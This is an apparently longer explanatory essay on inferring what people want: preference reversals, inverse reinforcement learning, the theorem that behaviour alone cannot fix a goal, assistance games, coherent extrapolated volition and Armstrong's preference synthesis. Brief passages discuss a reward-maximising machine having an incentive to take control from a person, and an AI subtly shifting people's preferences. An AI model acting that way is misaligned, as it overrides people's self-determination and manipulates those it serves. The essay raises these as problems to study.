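A person could be wrong about why they prefer something and still be right that they prefer it. But in 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the preference itself can depend on the question. Take these two bets:

- Bet A: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

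On average they pay almost the same:

A: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

B: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

When people are asked which of two such bets they would rather play, many choose the safer one, A. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for B. Suppose someone chooses A but would sell A for $3.80 and B for $5. If those prices are accurate, B is worth more to them than A, even though they chose A, so no single ranking fits all three answers.

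A common explanation is that people focus on different parts of the bet depending on the question. People naming a price think in dollars, so they start from the $16 and don't come down far enough, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so it is not limited to students answering hypothetical questions.

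These reversals have three possible explanations. The preference may be hidden, so that the person has a ranking of the bets but one of the questions distorts the answer. It may be noisy, so that the person has a ranking but makes random mistakes in reporting it. Or the person may form the preference during questioning, by working out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

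People who choose A but price B higher are much more common than people who choose B but price A higher. Random slips of equal size should produce both kinds of reversal about equally often, so noise alone doesn't explain the pattern, and an interviewer couldn't remove it by asking many times and averaging the answers. It is harder to tell whether the preference is hidden or constructed. A real ranking that one question consistently distorts would produce the same answers as a ranking the person makes up each time. As with the mug prices, the answers alone don't show which question to trust.

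Like Joe with his cake and fruit, people may care about both the prize and the odds without having a fixed rate for trading one for the other, so the question they are asked can affect which one they favor. People who construct a preference this way can still introspect accurately. Someone could decide how much traffic and kitchens matter while comparing the first few homes, apply those weights consistently, and report them correctly at the end.

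### What asking can establish

When someone has just chosen between options with clearly described features, their account of what mattered is good evidence of how they chose. This account is most useful to a system that has seen only a few of their choices. A system that has seen a hundred could estimate the weight of each feature directly from the choices, as the researchers did. The account is much weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the choice, because people can't report an influence they don't suspect.

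A leading question such as "You prefer mornings, don't you?" also encourages a person to agree and then find reasons. The swap experiments suggest that many people would do so even if they had said the opposite a minute before. An assistant would learn more by asking an open question before offering its own summary, then asking again later in different words. If the answers agree, the person probably has a stable preference, at least across those ways of asking. If they disagree, the fact that the person explained one answer more confidently is not a good reason to discard the other.

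Even perfect introspection might not resolve the conflict over the exercise class, because the person could truthfully put fitness first at bedtime and sleep first at half past five.

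## Inferring a goal from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for working out what someone wants by watching what they do instead of asking them. Researchers have proved some exact results about what these methods can't find out.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

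*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys these methods alongside very similar ones that economists developed separately. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred reward function improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

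### From choices to rewards

A typical method has four steps:

1. Describe the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and where each action tends to lead.
2. Guess a reward function.
3. Work out how someone with that reward function would behave.
4. Compare this with what the person did, adjust the guess to improve the match, and return to step 3 until no adjustment helps.

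Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. If the rule were that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out the correct reward function. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(k R(a)) / [exp(k R(a)) + exp(k R(b)) + …],

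where the sum covers every available option and k measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they almost always choose the best option. If an action has later consequences, the formula uses the action's own reward plus the rewards it can be expected to lead to.

With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

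R(a) − R(b) = (1/k) ln[P(a) / P(b)].

An observer can therefore estimate the difference in reward by counting choices. A large difference and a large k have the same effect on the counts, so the examples below set k to 1.

Economists and machine learning researchers use the same formula but interpret its randomness differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but that the observer can't see everything that affects them. Machine learning researchers treat the behaviour itself as partly random. A dawn cancellation could be a sensible response to a bad night's sleep that the gym has no record of, or it could be a slip.

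### Applying the formula to the exercise class

Suppose an assistant records twenty of the person's choices. Ten are at bedtime, all for the early class, and ten are at dawn, all for the late one. The inferred difference is

R(early) − R(late) = ln(10/10) = 0.

The method would give the same result for someone who didn't care which class they took and tossed a coin each time, so it can't distinguish conflict from indifference. With a thousand choices of each kind, the estimate would still be zero, and the assistant would be more confident in it.

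Now suppose the assistant happens to record fifteen bedtime choices and five dawn choices. The difference becomes ln(15/5) = ln 3, or about 1.10 in favour of the early class. With five bedtime choices and fifteen dawn choices, it is the same amount in favour of the late class. The person behaves identically in all three cases, and the inferred preference changes only because the assistant was watching at different times.

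An engineer could improve the predictions by giving the assistant separate reward functions for bedtime and dawn. But this wouldn't show which choice should take priority, just as the economist's finer descriptions of the two classes don't.

The engineer could instead replace random noise with present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards in the snack example. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) found that, under certain assumptions, choices usually contain enough information to infer such a bias. But the bias is hard to estimate precisely, because those assumptions don't capture preference reversals very well. Calling the extra weight a bias also already favours the bedtime choice.

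The same problem arises when researchers collect preference data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers often make people choose between options they can't rank, and that the resulting data look just like data from people who can rank them.

### Limits that apply even to rational people

Suppose the person really is noisily rational and the observer has unlimited data. Many reward functions still fit equally well. Take any reward function, and add a bonus whenever the person arrives somewhere and an equal charge whenever they leave. These cancel out, so they give the person no reason to act differently. In general, an observer can't distinguish R from

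R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s),

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount on later rewards and h is any function of the situation. When we add up the discounted rewards over time, each h(s′) cancels against the charge at the next step. Only −h(s₀) remains, which depends on where the person started and not on what they did.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no method can remove this ambiguity using expert behaviour alone, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions. Rawat and Rust mention an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits the behaviour perfectly only because it restates it.

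The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. A reward function could make a self-driving car drive like a human in the city but badly on country roads, because it reflects how city traffic moves as well as what drivers want. Experiments can help resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward function up to a constant, but only if the observer already knows the correct rule connecting rewards to behaviour.

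People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before deciding they like thrillers best. If an observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for them, but not how much better it is than the others. If it assumes instead that the person's behaviour settles into noisy rationality, it can also estimate the differences in reward. Both versions assume that the person is gradually discovering a fixed reward function.

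### Assistance games

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them can make the learning easier. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee, because it never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. They propose what is now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act together and both receive the person's reward. The person knows θ, the number or numbers that determine the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

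In one example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no idea of θ, and assumed the person was acting as if alone, would infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person gave up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot would infer that θ is about 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

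Assistance games express the hidden-goal model mathematically. The person has one goal, θ, which doesn't change and which they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate their game to earlier work on "hidden-goal" problems, in which a helper can't observe the goal. Later research allows far more possible goals, about 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero* (2025), but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective.

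The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects to this assumption in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*. He imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money and, when asked if they are sure, says yes. An AI that assumes people know their own reward functions has little reason to keep asking, and may start maximising money. Armstrong thinks people have only partial pictures of what they want, which work in familiar situations. An AI that understood this would ask further questions, such as whether the person would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them. He would have the AI build a reward function from such answers.

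An assistance game can treat the person's answers as unreliable, so that one "yes" doesn't settle the matter. That would avoid the disaster with the money, but it wouldn't help much with the exercise class, where the person sincerely gives one answer at bedtime and another at dawn. Because the game allows only one fixed θ, the robot has to treat at least one of these answers as an error, unless θ distinguishes bedtime from dawn. If θ does distinguish them, the robot again has to choose between two rankings.

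### Why any goal fits any behaviour

All these methods start with a rule about how rewards lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without one. Their argument uses three terms:

- A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every possible situation.
- A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation, as before.
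- A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

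For example, suppose R gives the person one point for every postage stamp they own and nothing for anything else. Suppose also that the planner makes people book a class at night and cancel it at dawn, whatever their reward function is. Together, the two explain the exercise log perfectly, as the behaviour of someone who wants only stamps but plans very badly. We reject this explanation because we don't believe people plan so badly, a belief that didn't come from the log.

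The theorem assumes that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. The policy also includes the person's answer to any question, since speaking is behaviour. An interview therefore helps only if we assume something about how people's answers relate to what they want.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The stamp explanation seems contrived, and scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

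| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π regardless of the reward | Zero for everything | They want nothing and just behave this way |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They always want to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do and always pick the worst option |

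If a planner and a reward function explain π, running the planner on the reward function produces π. A program that describes both is therefore also a description of π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each explanation in the table needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to this minimum.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to reproduce such details and separate them from what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that this always requires a longer program.

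Their argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on that conjecture. Suppose we somehow find the right planner p and the right reward function R. Define a new planner, −p, which reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. Given −R, it produces

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The new explanation fits the behaviour just as well. It adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as simple, and we can't use simplicity to choose between them. If the original describes someone who wants to be fit but struggles with early mornings, the new one describes someone who wants to be unfit and makes the opposite mistakes.

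Both arguments work only if the program is written in a reasonable computer language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### How bad the consequences could be

Regret is the difference between the best result a machine could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the machine can't rule that one out.

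To prove this, let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when a machine follows policy w and the reward function is R. Consider any other policy, m. If m has a regret of at least M/2 under R, there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, m scores more than M/2 higher than w under R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses this comparison, so w scores more than M/2 higher than m under −R. That means m has a regret of more than M/2 under −R.

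Suppose a machine has to choose one of two classes, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The worst possible mistake loses the person 2. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of at most 1, and the theorem implies that no other method has a better guarantee, even after a lifetime of observation. This limit applies only to the worst case. A machine with reasonable beliefs about which goals are likely could do much better on average, but it would have to get those beliefs from somewhere other than the behaviour.

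### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is compatible with people having goals, because an observer may be unable to recover a goal from behaviour even when the goal exists and is unique. For example, a chess program built to win might have a bug that makes it give away its queen in certain positions. The program has a definite objective, which we can read in the code. The theorem still applies to an observer who sees only the moves, because the same moves would fit a program built to lose that was bad at losing.

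Looking inside a person might help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants to win the money and thinks her cards are good enough. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the program's parts were labelled correctly. A human brain has no labels, so we would need further assumptions to interpret what we found.

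People work out what others want all the time, so many reject the theorem at first. Their guesses help them predict what their friends will do, and the friends often confirm those guesses. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

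Armstrong accepts that such guesses are usually good, and thinks this is because people use much the same mental equipment to understand others as to understand themselves. But programmers have to put these assumptions into a machine, often without noticing. For example, someone building a clickbait detector has to use their own judgement to pick out articles that people click on but don't really want to read. Armstrong also expects shared intuitions to become less reliable in very unfamiliar situations, which powerful AI might bring about.

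This answer seems right, and it makes the theorem less worrying for ordinary cases. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many assumptions that people share, so it could probably recognise the 6 p.m. alarm as a mistake. But no shared assumption settles the two friends' disagreement about the dawn cancellation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar disagreements about which choices are rational in the Allais gambles, where some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

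Their framework also raises a problem about who should be in control. Someone who plans imperfectly will get less of what they want than a perfect planner could get for them. A machine designed only to maximise that person's reward function would therefore have an incentive to take control away from them, even if it had inferred the function correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

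### How accurate the assumptions need to be

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. They did this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

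The encouraging result rules out such cases by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where a larger c means that a given action points more sharply to particular rewards. Improving the model then steadily lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be. Many plausible biases seem to satisfy the condition, although Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

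The researchers tested this with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play would therefore infer the wrong position for the pad. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers made their model of the players more realistic.

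This is good evidence that better models of human error can help when the goal is known. The players knew where to land, so the researchers could check the answer and tell which movements were mistakes. They also assumed that only one reward function fitted the data best, which sets aside the ambiguities described earlier.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, because two functions can be numerically close but recommend opposite choices. For example, one might give the early class 0.001 more than the late class, while the other gives it 0.001 less. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, they conclude that very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in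 the inferred reward.

Their measure is more relevant to an assistant that has to act on what it infers, since getting the ranking backwards is worse than getting the size of a difference wrong. The usual model isn't approximately right for the exercise class, because it treats the person's choices as random variation around one fixed reward, when those choices depend entirely on the time of day.

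### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour also doesn't show most of what people care about. Few people have had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but almost anyone could guess it. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can make such guesses because people value many things as means to other things they value. If we know that someone values their health and believes scorpions are dangerous, we can infer that they wouldn't want one in their bedroom.

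His method calculates the value of an outcome by adding its value in itself to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose someone rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would reduce their risk from 10% to 4%. If they don't value being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to them is

0.06 × 100 = 6.

An observer can also infer a goal from an action. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid the flu. An ordinary reward function would represent that they value both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that they want the vaccine because they want to avoid the flu.

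This method could help an assistant ask better questions and predict what people want in new situations. It doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes that people's values fit together rationally, given what they believe. That assumption is often sensible, but it is normative. The method also requires knowing how much weight the person gives to each basic value. Someone may want the early class for their health and the extra sleep for their mood, and weigh health and mood differently at bedtime than at dawn. Tracing both wants to these basic values would explain the conflict but not resolve it.

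De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when a desire rests on a false belief. He imagines someone who values smoking only because they think it has almost no effect on their health. An AI could infer both the desire and the mistake behind it, but that wouldn't settle whether it should help the person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts.

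## What a person would want if better informed: coherent extrapolated volition

The smoker who believes cigarettes are harmless may not want anything now that an AI should simply go along with, but there might still be something he would want if he knew the facts. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for a person's true goal in what an improved version of that person would want. The best-known such proposal in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it as the aim for a future superintelligence.

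### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A hasn't really helped him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

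To find someone's volition, an AI would build a detailed model of their mind and predict how it would change under certain improvements. Three of these concern the person alone:

- They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks spends another week on the problem and finds a simpler way.
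- They are more like the person they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. The model shows that he really hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

A fourth improvement is that people grow up further together, since they form their opinions in company.

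The third improvement puts Fred's ideals above his anger, which goes well beyond correcting a mistake about boxes. Yudkowsky justifies this by saying that Fred himself would want it. The AI first determines which desires Fred wants to count, and only then what to do based on them. This works for Fred because he is consistently against hatred. It wouldn't help the person with the exercise class if at bedtime they wanted to disregard their morning sleepiness, but at dawn they wanted to disregard their bedtime ambitions.

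### What happens when the answers disagree

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. Spread occurs when the improved person might end up wanting any of several things, depending on chance or on details the AI can't predict. Muddle occurs when the improved person contradicts themselves, like someone who doesn't want a banana if they get one and complains if they don't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They might agree at once, agree only after a long education, or find it incomprehensible.

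In the full proposal, "coherent" refers to strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and without strong opposition from others. The word doesn't imply that each person's wishes are consistent with one another, and Yudkowsky wrote that "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions."

Where the extrapolations diverge, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to decide. If the results are too chaotic, an early version should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI has a reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make anyone eat it.

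Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment website, describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three toppings at once, serve the one the person would enjoy most, or let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the predicted request varied wildly with how someone explained the problem, the helper could return to one of the first three options. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't uncover a true ranking of the toppings, and the methods might produce different pizzas.

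Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added that it was already obsolete because he had confused a procedure for deciding what to do next with a description of a good world to live in. Arbital treats CEV as much too complicated for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends giving that AI a limited task instead. In 2023, after a reader found a serious flaw in one method of combining people's wishes, Yudkowsky added a note saying that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing". These doubts are mostly about whether anyone could carry out the plan safely. Philosophers had already questioned whether an improved person would have definite wants at all.

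### Full information and its critics

According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy": a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. Railton's definition deals with Thoma's example about reading, because someone who knew everything could still want their ignorant self to read.

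Full-information accounts define what is good for someone, whereas CEV is a method an AI could use to estimate it. A reader made this distinction in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that compares the two. Unlike a definition, which has to work in every case, a method can be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer. But some objections to full-information accounts also apply to CEV.

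David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, and that each may affect a person's desires differently. For example, a medical treatment can be described by the chance of survival or by the chance of death. Giving someone all the facts doesn't determine which presentation should count.

In 1994, David Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, someone who has seen the rest of the world can't experience life in a closed religious community as someone who has known nothing else does. It might not help for the better-informed self to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end, because remembering a life from a completely different point of view is not the same as living it. Sobel also thought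 that so many memories might drive the person mad. In 1995, Connie Rosati argued that the lives may call for such different characters that no single point of view could take them all in.

In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replied to Sobel that an AI could predict what each life would be like and judge it by the person's present values, so nobody would need to live them all. He also doubted that living a life always puts someone in the best position to judge it. For example, if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give him any now.

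The heroin example convincingly shows that an improved self doesn't need to have tried everything. But somebody then has to decide which changes of mind count as learning and which as damage. A person's present values may also be too vague to judge very different lives. Yudkowsky conceded that the effects of experiencing lives in a particular order lead into "much thornier territory".

### Two orders of reflection

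Don Loeb and other critics worried that the order in which people learn things could affect what they end up wanting. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to take over her parents' farm or become a lawyer in the city, and an AI tries to find out what she would want if she understood both lives. It does this by predicting how a year of each would change her.

Let f be the weight Ruth gives to what the farm offers, and 1 − f the weight she gives to what the city offers. She starts at f = 0.5. Living either life for a year raises the weight she gives it. If that weight was at least 0.4 before the year, it moves halfway to 1. If it was less than 0.4, she has too little sympathy with that life to see much in it, and the weight moves only a tenth of the way to 1.

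If she tries the farm first, f rises to 0.75. The city's weight is then 0.25, and a year there raises it only to 0.325, which leaves f at 0.675. Trying the city first reverses these results. More experience doesn't bring the two versions of Ruth together either. When the farm comes first, each further round of both lives changes f to

0.9 × (f + 1)/2,

which settles at about 0.82. When the city comes first, f settles at about 0.18.

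| Order | Start | After one year | After a year of each | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm first | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.82 |
| City first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.18 |

Both versions of Ruth have lived both lives and know the same facts about them, but one firmly wants the farm and the other the city. Neither order of living them was less reasonable. Asking the two Ruths which order was better wouldn't help, because each would probably be grateful for the one that taught her to appreciate the life she now prefers.

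So if Ruth's true goal is whatever she would want after learning about both lives, it isn't unique. It isn't recoverable either, because although the AI has predicted both routes perfectly, nothing in Ruth's present mind determines which one to use. And neither final want can be the existing goal that explains what she does now, since she doesn't have it yet.

The numbers are invented, so they show only that this could happen. If each year added a fixed amount to one side, the order wouldn't matter. If each year always moved the weight halfway, the order would matter differently, because Ruth would end up preferring whichever life she had tried most recently. Psychologists could study which of these is closest to the truth for a given person and question.

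Yudkowsky's proposal allows for cases like this. Ruth's volition has a large spread, so the AI should leave the choice to her. But the AI has to try both orders to notice the spread, because each order alone gives a clear answer.

Another suggestion, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to let many improved versions of a person vote and bargain as a parliament. Yudkowsky called this the best model yet offered. But if half the members had started on the farm and half in the city, a simple vote would be tied, and changing the membership would change the result. The parliament could give Ruth a fair procedure for deciding, but whoever chose its members would have helped to decide the outcome.

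### Would Ruth have to listen?

Even if every order led to the farm, Ruth, who has tried neither life, might still choose the city. Rosati questioned whether a fully informed self would have any authority over an actual person who had no reason to see its judgements as their own. Sobel imagined a more extreme case, an improved self so used to its own abilities that it thinks the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might feel about living with severe brain damage.

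Yudkowsky suspected that this verdict would come from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An improved self without that tendency could judge the ordinary life by what it is like for the person living it. That may well solve Sobel's case, but the improved self would then depend partly on its designers' views about which human traits to keep.

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a superintelligence could go further and overrule a decision that the person's future self would look back on with horror. Yet he also wrote that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. That leaves people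 free to disagree with the CEV, but it doesn't explain what would entitle the AI to act against their decisions.

### What idealisation can still do

The answers to many questions probably don't depend on the order of reflection. Whichever life Ruth tries first, she will not want to drink poison, and she will probably want her parents to be looked after. An AI could try many reasonable orders and act only where the results agree. Agreement would be good evidence, though not proof, since the orders might all share a fault. If each included a year on heroin, they might all end in a desire for heroin.

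It may also be enough to imagine the person as only slightly better informed. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Bringing the lemonade means guessing what the friend would say after looking inside, and the friend can easily correct a wrong guess. Small factual corrections like this avoid most of the problems with order and authority. They don't settle the conflict over the exercise class, because the person knows the relevant facts both at bedtime and at dawn.

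A third reply is that an idealised preference is a standard to approach rather than a fact to detect. Ruth could ask herself what she might think after a year on the farm, talk to people who have lived there, and then make up her own mind. Yudkowsky describes his own moral thinking similarly, as "chipping away at the question", and expects that people will have to find some answers by making the decision. This seems the most plausible way to use the idea when different orders lead to different results. But it means an AI couldn't read off the answer in advance, because part of the answer depends on a choice Ruth hasn't made.

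### Building a preference instead of finding one

Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described the aim as a system that would "discover" the goals we would want on reflection. Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, has proposed that an AI should instead build a utility function from a person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents this research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis.

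Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Treating these as the raw material is an assumption that he openly chooses to make. The AI would then do roughly the following:

1. Collect partial preferences from around one moment in the person's life, partly by predicting their answers to short hypothetical questions. Long arguments could create new preferences, so the questions stay close to the person's present state of mind.
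2. Estimate how strongly the person holds each preference, and give less weight to those about very unfamiliar situations.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered.
4. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences. A wish to be more generous would strengthen their generous desires, but a vague ideal needn't override a strong love for someone.
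5. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up, then check that the result wouldn't lead to disaster.

In its simplest form, the result is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where each u scores an option x on one group of preferences and each w is a weight. The result can correct false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the AI would count the desire to be happy and advise against the relationship. It doesn't make the person morally better, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function.

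The exercise class shows how much the result depends on the designer's choices. Suppose that at bedtime the person gives a weight of 7 to fitness, which favours the early class, and 3 to sleep, which favours the evening class. At dawn the weights are 2 and 8. A simple average gives 4.5 for the early class and 5.5 for the evening class, so the evening class wins. If the designer counts bedtime twice, perhaps because the person is more alert then, the early class wins by about 5.3 to 4.7. Armstrong recognises a similar problem in deciding how long a period to average over. A short period gives too much influence to passing urges, and a longer one leaves more time for the person's values to drift or for others to manipulate them.

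Armstrong hopes that most such choices won't matter much, as long as every reasonable version avoids terrible outcomes. The method is also open to revision. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and Armstrong says that working through the example suggested a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

This is a middle position between finding one true goal and giving up on a single answer. The partial preferences are real, and a synthesis can represent them well or badly, but the finished utility function doesn't exist until someone builds it. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is likely to remain stable if an AI modifies itself, not because he thinks people have one. But a utility function gives every pair of options a ranking or a tie, even where the person has neither. If Ruth can't weigh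 her parents' farm against a legal career, the function will still rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to utility functions partly because they ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other.

Armstrong also expects that people who are told "this is what you really prefer" will almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggests involving them in building the function, which would let them question the choices behind it. He also considers letting the AI subtly shift their preferences towards the result, if the result seems safe. That would undermine the advantage of stating the choices openly, because the AI would have partly caused the person's agreement.

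## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and approval

Technology companies record what people click on, how long they stay and which answers they approve of, and train their systems to get more of the same. These records are a rough substitute for a person's complete utility function, which nobody has built. Researchers studying these systems have found that different measures of what one person wants can conflict, and that a system can change the wants it measures.

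### A feed that is hard to put down

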